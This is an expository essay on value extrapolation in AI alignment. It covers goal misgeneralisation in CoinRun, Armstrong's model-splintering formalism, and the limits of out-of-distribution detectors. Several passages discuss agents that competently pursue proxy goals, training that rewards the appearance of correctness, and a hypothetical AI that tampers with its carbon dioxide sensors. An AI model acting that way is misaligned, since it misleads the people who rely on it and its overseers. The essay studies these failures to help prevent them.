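# Out-of-distribution detection, transfer learning and active reward learning as resources for value extrapolation

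## What is value extrapolation, and why do learned rewards need it?

Value extrapolation means extending a goal, preference or reward that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learned in one setting to another setting, where the concepts behind it no longer relate to each other in the same way. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, of the Oxford company Aligned AI, made it a research programme in the early 2020s. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act in accordance with human values. It is also related to an old problem in machine learning, that systems tend to do worse on data unlike their training data.

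*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart was a good definition of death because it was easy to check and was accompanied by permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. A police AI that had learned this definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons in a modern hospital. Surgery had separated features that used to occur together, so doctors adopted a definition based on the brain. A technology for repairing dead brains would force them to change the definition again.

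### Rewards, and where they come from

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The reward function scores states or actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) writes it as R: S × A × S → ℝ, which takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns a number. The intended reward is the reward function that the designers or users want the agent to pursue.

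A small video game called CoinRun shows how training can fail to capture the intended reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a platform game whose levels a program generates from random seeds. The agent's character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps, and only collecting the coin gives a reward.

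To measure how much agents overfit, Cobbe and colleagues trained them on one set of levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. But the same generator produced both sets, and it always put the coin at the far right. If one agent heads for the coin and another heads for the right-hand end of the level, and they dodge obstacles equally well, their scores will match in both training and testing. "Get the coin" and "go right" are different reward functions that agree on every level the generator can produce.

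Reward functions that all fit the same training data are candidate rewards. A proxy reward is a candidate that agrees with the intended reward in training but can differ from it elsewhere, as "go right" does in CoinRun. It relies on a spurious feature, which predicts the reward in training but is not what anyone meant to reward. CoinRun has more than two candidates. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent might instead be heading for the tall, left-facing wall at the end of the level, though their extra experiments favoured "go right" over this hypothesis.

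A programmer can write CoinRun's reward in one line, but nobody knows how to do that for a helpful answer or considerate driving, so developers use rewards learned from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses records of a person's behaviour to infer which reward function the person seems to be maximising. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

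Learning from people makes the ambiguity worse, if anything. A person's behaviour usually fits many reward functions, a difficulty long known in inverse reinforcement learning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that even a system trained only on correct labels may learn to predict either what is correct or what the human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal on the training data because they differ only where the engineer would be wrong, and a training set of correct labels has no such cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, raises the related risk that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness instead of a finished task, and that over a long run of actions a small gap between the two can affect many later steps before anyone detects it.

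### When training and use come apart

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. An input or situation unlike those in training is out-of-distribution (OOD). An agent in an OOD situation may fail by losing its competence, as when a CoinRun agent runs into the first monster, or by competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

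Langosco and colleagues produced the second kind of failure by moving the coin. Agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level generally ignored it when it was elsewhere, dodged the obstacles, and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, replicated the result. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues consider this failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one mostly causes accidents.

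Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state the idea formally. Write opt(R) for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most expected reward under R. A policy π misgeneralises if there is some other reward R′ such that

- on the training environments, π ≈ opt(R′) ≈ opt(R);
- on the new environments, π ≈ opt(R′), but opt(R′) ≉ opt(R).

This leaves a loophole. Any behaviour at all maximises some reward, if only the reward that pays the same for everything, so a policy that jitters in a corner would also have its R′. Langosco and colleagues close the loophole with a comparison between "agents", which optimise a reward, and "devices", which are policies that optimise nothing. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the policy did in one run. They compute how probable τ is under each hypothesis, averaging over possible rewards R in one case and possible devices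 d in the other:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η stands for the prior weight on each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation then means that reward in the new environment is low while p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. The answer depends on the priors, and the sums are hard to compute for anything large, but in a small gridworld Langosco and colleagues did calculate them.

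Langosco and colleagues also list two conditions for the failure to arise. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent only memorises sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended reward in training but not later. Both conditions are easily met, because nearly every practical task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage when they use simpler features than the intended reward does, or when they provide reward more often. In CoinRun, for example, the agent can make progress to the right at almost every step of a level but can reach the coin only once.

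Predicting which proxy an agent will learn would help, but the evidence on how to do so is mixed. In another of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different goals, then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs. The two studies used different objects and training set-ups, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they give designers little reason to trust a general rule about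 which feature an agent will follow.

Brown and Young found that each agent's preferences over pairs of objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training had required this. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object using some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second stage had trained the agent on something else. The mazes are deliberately simple, but Brown and Young argue that the question is pressing for frontier AI systems, which go through several stages of training, some of them meant to shape the system's values.

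### Four definitions

Armstrong and Gorman treat goal misgeneralisation as one instance of a broader problem and distinguish four terms. Model splintering occurs when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the transition to another. Value splintering, or reward splintering, occurs when model splintering makes a value function, reward function, goal or preference invalid. Concept extrapolation remedies model splintering by extending an old concept or feature so that it also applies in the new model. Value extrapolation is the special case in which the concept being extended, such as a reward function, goal or human preference, specifies what to pursue.

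These definitions rest on the view that nearly all human concepts, outside mathematics, are labels for bundles of correlated features, and that a label stops working when the correlations break. *Reward splintering for AI design* applies the same view to happiness. The correlations can break because the world changes, as it did for death, or because the agent gains a new ability. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI whose reward is a low concentration of carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors. The readings follow the actual concentration while the AI can affect only the air, but may stop doing so once it can interfere with the sensors.

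In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong placed changes to a model of the world on a continuum, from adopting a new basic theory of what exists to the trivial case of deciding whether a car in a new colour is still a car. Some old concepts have one clear successor in the new model. Armstrong's example was energy, which means something slightly different after relativity but clearly continues the earlier concept. Other concepts have several successors, such as the everyday notion of temperature, which developed into both a quantity in physics, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the study of how warm people feel.

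So a distribution shift need not splinter a concept or a reward. Repainting a fleet of cars changes the distribution of colours but leaves the concept of a car intact. Splintering is also close to underspecification, the machine-learning term for when one training procedure could return many predictors that perform about equally well. CoinRun's reward is underspecified from the first training level, but it splinters only when the agent meets levels on which the candidate rewards disagree. An agent would need to recognise when this happens.

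### Armstrong's formalism

In 2020 Armstrong gave the idea a mathematical form in the first post of a sequence, *Generalised models*; later posts recast it in category theory. Armstrong saw other approaches as starting from an ideal model and studying how well a practical one approximates it. Armstrong wanted to study the step from one imperfect model to the next, without assuming that anyone has the ideal.

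A model is a triple M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, which are properties of a situation that can be true or false or take a value, such as the pressure in a room. E is the set of environments where the model is supposed to hold, and each environment assigns a value to every feature. Q is a probability distribution over E, and it gives the model's predictions, which are the probabilities of some features given others. In a simple model of a gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, E contains ordinary rooms and tubes under standard conditions, and Q encodes the ideal gas law, so any three of the features determine the fourth.

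Let M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗} be a second model. Roughly, M∗ is a refinement of M if it covers every environment that M covers and does at least as well there. A projection q makes the connection. It maps a part of E∗, called E₀∗, onto the whole of E. For the gas, M∗ might use the van der Waals equation, which takes account of the volume that the gas's own molecules occupy. The new model needs that volume as an extra feature, and q simply forgets it, so that several environments in E∗ can project to the same one in E. To compare the two sets of predictions, one carries Q∗ back along q. For any subsets E₁ and E₂ of E,

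Q₀∗(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all environments that q sends into E₁. M∗ refines M if Q₀∗ is at least as good as Q, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

Now add a reward function R on E. A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ on E∗ that returns the old score wherever the old model applied:

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E₀∗.

The equation does not constrain environments outside E₀∗, so R will usually have many refactorings. Armstrong provisionally defines M∗ as splintering R if some refactorings of R differ on environments to which Q∗ gives non-zero probability.

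In CoinRun, E is the set of levels with the coin at the far right, E∗ is the set of levels with the coin anywhere, and q maps each original level to itself. The reward functions "get the coin" and "go right" both satisfy the equation, but they give different rewards on any level with the coin in the middle. If such levels have some chance of occurring, the reward has splintered.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

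Armstrong's example uses two kinds of object invented by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, "rubes" and "bleggs", which a factory robot has to tell apart. In training, every object clearly belongs to one kind or the other, but the robot later encounters an object that doesn't.

| Feature | Rube | Blegg | New object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red | blue | red |
| Shape | cube | egg | egg |
| Surface | smooth | furred | furred |
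| In the dark | does not glow | glows | does not glow |
| Filling | palladium | vanadium | vanadium |

Suppose a model M has only two features, colour and surface. Its E contains ordinary rubes and bleggs, and its Q makes an object red if and only if it is smooth. R is the number of rubes, computed by counting red objects. Suppose M is then refined to a model with all five features. Counting red objects (R_red) and counting smooth objects (R_smooth) are both refactorings of R, as is every blend αR_red + (1 − α)R_smooth with α between 0 and 1. As long as only ordinary rubes and bleggs can turn up, all of these give the same total, so the three extra features cause no splintering. Finer colour distinctions cause none either. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, colour still separates the two kinds perfectly.

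But R_red scores the new object 1, R_smooth scores it 0, and a blend scores it α, which can be any number in between. The training data doesn't favour any of these scores over the others. A robot that had learned R_red and one that had learned R_smooth would both keep sorting without pausing, but they would put the object in different bins.

The preliminary definition is too strict to be useful. Suppose the next object is a normal rube. "Count the red objects" is a refactoring, but so is "count the red objects, except for this one", and the two give the object different rewards. Under this definition, every new object, even an exact copy of one from training, splinters every reward. (This is Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour predicate that fits all past evidence but gives absurd predictions.) Armstrong therefore restricts attention to natural refactorings. R∗ is natural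 if it approximately matches R on E₀∗ and can be defined simply from R and the new features, which must themselves be simply defined. In the full definition, M∗ splinters R when R has no natural refactoring on M∗, or when it has several that differ by more than a tolerable amount.

The definition of "natural" thus depends on "simply", which is itself undefined. Armstrong suggests that it might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes something, but leaves this open, along with how much error "approximately" permits. The missing definition matters because what is simple depends on the vocabulary. A reward stated in terms of temperature may extend differently from the same reward stated as divergence from a standard temperature, although both describe the same rooms. A person sees at once that "all red objects except this one" is a cheat, but the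 formalism can exclude it only once someone supplies a measure of simplicity that rates it as less simple than "all red objects".

The order in which an agent learns about features can also affect how it extends its reward. Suppose an agent trains where all red things are cubes, and its model contains only colour. It then moves to a world where colour and shape vary independently. Since it still sees only colour, it extends its reward by counting red things. When it later learns to see shape, it can keep counting red things without any conflict. Each step allowed only one natural refactoring, but going directly from the training data to the final model allows two, because the original reward could have been for cubes. Armstrong concludes that an agent should check for splintering against a model of its training environment, not against its latest revision of the reward. Otherwise it can settle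 on one interpretation of the reward merely because of the order in which it learned about the features.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said the formalism might be too general, since it was easy to build toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. Armstrong thought the difficulty of extrapolating actual human values was far more an experimental question than a theoretical one. That seems right. The formalism lets us state precisely what has gone wrong when a reward splinters, but not identify the refactoring that people would endorse.

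The name "value extrapolation" invites confusion with an older proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which suggested that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more the people we wished to be. That proposal derives values from an idealised version of the person, whereas value extrapolation extends the concept itself from one model to the next and can begin without a theory of human psychology.

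### What an extrapolating agent has to do

When a CoinRun agent that has learned to "go right" enters a level where the coin lies halfway along, it must notice that something relevant has changed before it can extrapolate its reward. Ordinary training gives it no reason to notice, because it can go right as easily as before. Out-of-distribution detection, the set of methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, is the obvious resource. But these methods can also flag a level with unusual scenery, and the agent needs to react to the position of the coin rather than the colour of the sky.

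It then has to list the candidate rewards. One method is diversification, which trains several predictors that agree on the labelled data and disagree on new data. The full list is far too long to use, but Armstrong suggests that unlabelled data from the new setting can shorten it by showing which features no longer occur together. For example, if the coin moves and the wall does not, it is worth distinguishing a reward for reaching the coin from one for reaching the right-hand end. Rewards for the left and right halves of the coin need separating only if half-coins start to appear.

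It must then choose among the candidates or ask a person. Active reward learning is the study of which questions to ask so that the answers resolve as much uncertainty about the reward as possible. In CoinRun, one question is enough because the designers know the coin was the goal. Armstrong distinguishes this from cases in which people's preferences are underdefined. Someone who has always treated a stopped heart as death may not know whether a patient whose brain could be rebuilt is dead, and asking again will not produce an answer.

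Meanwhile the agent has to act acceptably. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several separate reward functions instead of their sum, is relevant here. In many CoinRun levels, a cautious agent could satisfy both candidate reward functions by running to the right-hand end before coming back for the coin. The order matters because collecting the coin ends the level. Some conflicts don't allow the agent to satisfy both candidates. The police AI must either arrest the surgeon or leave the surgeon alone, and if no human answers in time, it needs a way to judge which mistake would be worse.

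## Can out-of-distribution detection tell an agent when its values no longer apply?

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label an aeroplane as one or the other, because it has no other labels. It assumes that the classes in its training data are the only ones that exist, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed-set assumption. OOD detection drops this assumption. It gives each input x a score s(x) for how familiar it looks, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold τ.

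Hendrycks (2022), in *Machine Learning Safety*, suggests passing flagged cases to a human or falling back on a fail-safe policy. Detection is a more modest goal than generalisation, because a detector only has to warn that the system's answer on an unfamiliar input may be a guess, without supplying the right one. Such a warning would still be useful for the CoinRun agent, since it could stop the agent from running past a coin in the middle of the level, even if the agent did not know what to do instead.

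### How detectors score an input

Most detectors take a network that someone has already trained and compute a score from its last layers. Let e(x) be the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, known as the features of x. Let f₁(x), …, f_K(x) be the logits, the network's raw outputs for each of its K classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x).

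The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, s(x) = max_k p(k | x), which is the network's confidence in its predicted class. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016.

Softmax discards some information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network with two classes gives 99.97% to the first class whether the logits are 10 and 2 or 2 and −6, although the first pair might reflect much stronger evidence. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) therefore proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits:

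E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x).

The energies in the example are about −10 and −2. Ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix C that all classes share, and scores an input by its distance from the nearest mean:

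s(x) = −min_k (e(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_k).

The matrix C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot. The method assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud of the same shape, which may not hold in a deep network. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by measuring how far a new input's feature vector lies from the closest few in the training data. This requires storing and maintaining the training vectors, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*.

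Density models learn the probability density p(x) of the training inputs and flag any input with low density. Hendrycks recalls that in 2016 such models detected unfamiliar images little better than chance, and did worse than the softmax baseline.

### Results on near and far shifts

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input x scores higher than a randomly chosen new input x′, with ties counting half:

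AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(x′)).

Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The second measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. It is the share of new inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The "positives" here are the familiar inputs, so a false positive is a new input that the detector accepts as familiar.

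How well a detector works depends on the kind of new input. In a far shift, the new inputs are quite unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures for a network trained on everyday objects, while in a near shift they belong to new classes that resemble the old ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, using a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. They included SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations before scoring.

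| Detector | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.2% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.3% | 62.9% | 55.4% | 85.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.2% | 34.1% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| SCALE | 96.5% | 16.5% | 81.4% | 59.8% |

SCALE misses about one in six far cases and three in five near cases. Larger pretrained models have not removed the gap. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. With a small set of everyday photographs as the familiar data, the detector separates handwritten digits from them perfectly. But on NINCO, one of the near sets for ImageNet, it accepts 61% of new images as familiar at the standard threshold.

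A detector that ranks well on one network can also rank poorly on another. In the tests by Yahiaoui and colleagues, a method called ASH had an AUROC of 95.7% on far out-of-distribution data with the network used in the table, but only 51.6% and 44.6% with two transformer networks. The Mahalanobis detector rose from 74.3% to 92.6% with the first of these transformers. A developer choosing a detector for an agent would have to test it on that agent's network.

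These benchmarks mostly test changes of meaning, where the input belongs to a class that the network never learned. Changes of appearance, such as a cartoon dog in place of a photographed one, keep the class the same, and a useful system should usually cope with them. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, therefore ran a second set of tests in which noisy photographs, sketches and paintings of known classes also counted as familiar. The best detector's average AUROC dropped from 87.8% to 77.4%, and the energy score's on one network dropped from 82.0% to 67.5%. With another network, the energy score fell to 48.0% on the hardest near set, slightly worse than chance. So a detector that seems good at finding new classes may largely be reacting to anything that looks unusual.

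### Why most alarms would be false

Benchmarks tend to mix familiar and new inputs in large numbers, whereas an agent in use may meet new cases only rarely. Let π be the share of situations that are truly new, r the share of new situations that the detector catches, and f the share of familiar situations that it wrongly flags. The proportion of alarms that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

A detector with an FPR95 of 5%, far better than any in the table, catches 95% of new cases at the standard threshold and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If one situation in 1,000 is new, then 1,000 situations produce about 51 alarms, 50 of them false. A supervisor would probably stop reading the alarms, since only about 1.9% of them are right.

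Even catching every new case would raise the share of correct alarms to only 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one in 1,050 familiar cases while still catching 95% of the new ones. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC shows whether a detector can do this, because FPR95 fixes the false-alarm rate at one in 20 and AUROC averages over all thresholds.

The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. An agent that has just moved to a new country or started a new job may face mostly new situations, and then the same detector would be right most of the time. But the designer has to set the threshold before knowing how common new situations will be.

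### What familiar data can teach

A detector has to learn the boundary between familiar and new while seeing only one side of it. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out in 2022 when this is possible. They call a pair of distributions, one familiar and one new, a domain. If a share α of test inputs is new, a detector h has risk

R^α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

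where R_in and R_out are its average losses on familiar and new inputs. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable risk in every one of them.

Their first impossibility result concerns domains in which the two distributions overlap, so that some inputs could have come from either. The best detector accepts these ambiguous inputs if new cases are rare and rejects them if new cases are common. It therefore depends on α, the share of new cases, and the lowest achievable risk, plotted against α, is a bent line. An algorithm trained only on familiar data can't learn α from its data, so it has to choose one detector for every α. That detector's risk is a straight line in α, so it can't match the lowest achievable risk everywhere, however much familiar data the algorithm has.

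Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when no input could be both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Fang and colleagues proved this under conditions on how flexible the detector is. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the result by removing those conditions and allowing the amount of data needed to differ from one domain to another. The result holds because any finite sample fits infinitely many domains, which differ in what lies between the sampled points. An extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves impossibility results for AUROC too, so judging detectors by how they rank inputs doesn't avoid the problem.

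Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that every new input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any point within τ of a training example and reject the rest, which is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold. It never accepts a new input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. Detection is also learnable when the probability densities are smooth enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such conditions may explain why detectors do well on far shifts in practice despite the impossibility theorems.

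A gap of this kind seems unlikely to help with values. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes a few pixels, while two ordinary training levels differ in the position of every platform and monster, so the pixel change from moving the coin is well within the normal range of variation. The change would stand out in a space where the coin's position was one of only a few coordinates, but a designer must already know that the coin matters to choose that space.

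### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance-based detectors measure how unusual the input's features are, and confidence-based detectors measure how uncertain the network's prediction is among its known labels. Both quantities often correlate with novelty, but either can be high for a familiar input or low for a novel one.

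To show the first problem, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them, and no formula applied to its features can recover that information. To estimate how much error is unavoidable, they trained a classifier directly on features from both familiar and new images, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's error was above 5% on a hard near-OOD set.

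A second problem is that most features are irrelevant to any given shift. When Li and colleagues used the new data to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector gained more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one kind of new image made detection worse on others, so an agent can't choose the right directions in advance without knowing what the shift will be.

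Confidence is also an unreliable sign that an image is familiar. A network may be unsure how to label a familiar photograph of a desk because it contains several objects from the known classes. Confidence-based detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating such images from images of new classes. Networks also labelled unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as confidently as ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, confidence-based detectors accepted an average of more than 60% of new images as familiar at the standard threshold.

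Li and colleagues also examined common fixes. One is to train several networks, or to estimate a probability distribution over one network's parameters, and treat disagreement as a sign of novelty. But this measures uncertainty about the parameters, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, that uncertainty would vanish, and the method would not flag a picture of an aeroplane as novel.

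Another repair is to show the network some outliers during training and teach it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, who helped to develop the method, reports that it generalises to new kinds of anomaly. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance. The detector also depends on which outliers its designers chose. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proved that, for the energy score trained with outliers, the ideal solution is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from those outliers.

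Li and colleagues argue that the criticism also applies to density models, even though these estimate p(x) directly. A detector needs the probability that x is new, which depends on the ratio p(x | new) / p(x), and p(x) alone doesn't determine that probability. In their example, familiar data come from a normal distribution around 0 and new data from one around 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be new. Used as a detector, it has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and does better, with an AUROC of about 0.92. But one can only know to choose that model after learning where the new data lie.

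I think the argument succeeds against treating any of these scores as a general test of novelty. It doesn't rule out detectors that work on particular shifts, as the results on far shifts show. The example of the dogs is still worrying for agents, because an agent that learned to "go right" may have had little reason to represent where the coin was. If so, its features would barely change when the coin moved, and it would keep going right with the same confidence.

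### Novelty that matters to the reward

A perfect detector of statistical novelty would still flag a harmless purple sky in CoinRun. Distinguishing changes of meaning from changes of appearance doesn't identify which novelty affects the reward, because the distinction is defined relative to a classifier's labels. For example, moving the coin splinters the reward without introducing a new kind of object.

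Dai and colleagues' detector comes closer to the problem. It divides an image into parts, predicts a class for each part, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in training. Their motivating example is a picture of a dog (a known class) in the sea beside a shark (an unknown one). An ordinary network labelled the whole picture with 52.9% confidence, mostly because of the dog. The new method lowered this to 20.8%. Concepts also splinter when features that used to occur together no longer do. But the method treats all combinations alike, so a dog beside an unfamiliar vegetable could trigger the same warning as a beating heart in a patient whose brain has died.

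Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put the difficulty to Armstrong in an extreme form. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps growing to lengths never seen before, so an agent that tracks its length is out of distribution almost every day. Past data cannot settle whether a concept will continue as before or flip once the chain is one block longer.

A distance-based detector would have this problem. Suppose its training data cover one year in which the blockchain grew steadily. A year after training ends, the chain's length is 5.2 standard deviations above the training mean, and the distance keeps increasing. Dropping length as a feature would fix this, but only because we already know that nobody's values depend on it. Filan contrasted the blockchain with a change that switched off everyone's consciousness. Both add something new to the world, and Filan asked whether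 the whole approach might fail because it is impossible to tell trivial additions from important ones.

Armstrong accepted that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but said the number of useful ones is not. An agent need only extrapolate the concepts that human values depend on, and few people care about the blockchain for its own sake. Armstrong would also ignore arbitrary flips in preference unless there was evidence for them. If Filan wanted a high bank balance only until a certain date, that preference should have shown in what Filan said or did.

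This answers the blockchain example but relies on a prior judgement of relevance. Armstrong conceded in the same exchange that we use human judgement to tell the trivial change from the non-trivial one. An agent could learn some of that judgement from people's behaviour, as Armstrong suggests. This would work less well for a change that nobody has yet had reason to think about, because people's behaviour would not reflect it.

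### Checking the reward instead of the input

Armstrong's alternative is to test for splintering directly. The agent keeps a model of its training environment and considers the natural candidate rewards R₁, …, Rₙ that fit the training data. In a new situation e it computes how far they disagree, for example as

D(e) = max |R_i(e) − R_j(e)| over all pairs i, j,

and raises an alarm when D(e) exceeds a tolerance. With "get the coin" and "go right" as candidates, a purple sky leaves D at zero and a coin in the middle of the level does not. A longer blockchain also leaves D at zero, provided that the measure of naturalness excludes rewards that flip at a particular block. Practical relatives of the test measure disagreement among reward models or use a classifier to compare high-reward events in the old and new settings.

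The test can also reveal shifts that nobody could see during training. Suppose the factory robot that sorts rubes and bleggs learns to look inside them. It finds that every rube in training contained palladium, but many of the rubes now arriving contain vanadium. Its reward might have been for red objects or for palladium ones, so the reward has splintered. The objects look the same from outside, so a detector that used only the robot's original features would raise no alarm.

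The researcher Koen Holtman objected that this ties OOD detection too closely to changes in an agent's model. Holtman imagined a classifier for small colour pictures that is trained only on black cats and white dogs and learns to tell them apart by colour. If it is then shown white cats and black dogs, it is out of distribution, but its model has not been refined, because its features are the same pixels as before and its learned probabilities have not changed. Holtman therefore distinguished leaving the distribution, which happens to a classifier, from splintering, which a learning system does to itself. Alternatively, Holtman described the two as one problem with two separate causes.

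Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a remedy for one might work for the other. Holtman agreed that an agent already in trouble has much the same options either way, but thought the two causes need different prevention. Designers can address the first by controlling the environment or having the agent watch for changes in it. They can address the second by changing the learning system, and Holtman recommended defining rewards only on raw sensor readings and motor commands, so that later revisions of the model can't alter what the reward refers to. This would protect a reward from changes in the agent's concepts but not from changes in the world or in the agent's abilities, as the AI that can interfere with its carbon dioxide sensors shows.

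Armstrong's formalism can describe Holtman's classifier. The features stay the same, and the set of environments grows to include white cats, much as CoinRun's set of levels grew when the coin moved. "Black animals" and "cats" then become two refactorings that disagree. But an outside observer, rather than the classifier, has made this change to the model. The objection shows that an agent which checks for splintering only when it revises its model may never run the check. It would need to run a check on every input or have something else trigger one.

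A conventional detector could do that job. If the splintering test dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the earlier example and kept all the true ones, about two alarms in three would be right instead of one in 50. The combination would still miss every case the first detector missed. For near shifts, that could be more than half of all cases. Holtman expected uncertainty measures to prevent many failures but warned against counting on them to catch every bad situation. Armstrong also regarded detection as a matter of degree.

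Running the splintering test on every input would avoid those misses but require more computation. The test can also only find disagreements among candidates the agent has. If training left Holtman's classifier with colour as its only candidate, a white cat would produce no disagreement, and the classifier would label it "dog" with high confidence.

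## Can robust training make a system learn the intended goal?

Robust training changes the data or the training objective to try to make a network learn the intended feature in the first place, so that it doesn't have to rely on colour alone, as Holtman's classifier does.

### Why networks learn spurious features

A spurious feature lets a network give the right answer for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease. This works as long as the hospital is a good predictor of who is ill.

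When a spurious feature and the intended one both predict the label, training tends to favour whichever is easier to learn, which is called simplicity bias. Something similar happens even in a linear classifier. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier receives two features, x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, which both predict the label perfectly. The classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes w₁ three times as fast as w₂, because x₁ is three times as large. After any number of steps, the weights are 3c and c for some positive number c. On a new input where the features disagree, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, the output is 9c − c = 8c, so the classifier follows x₁.

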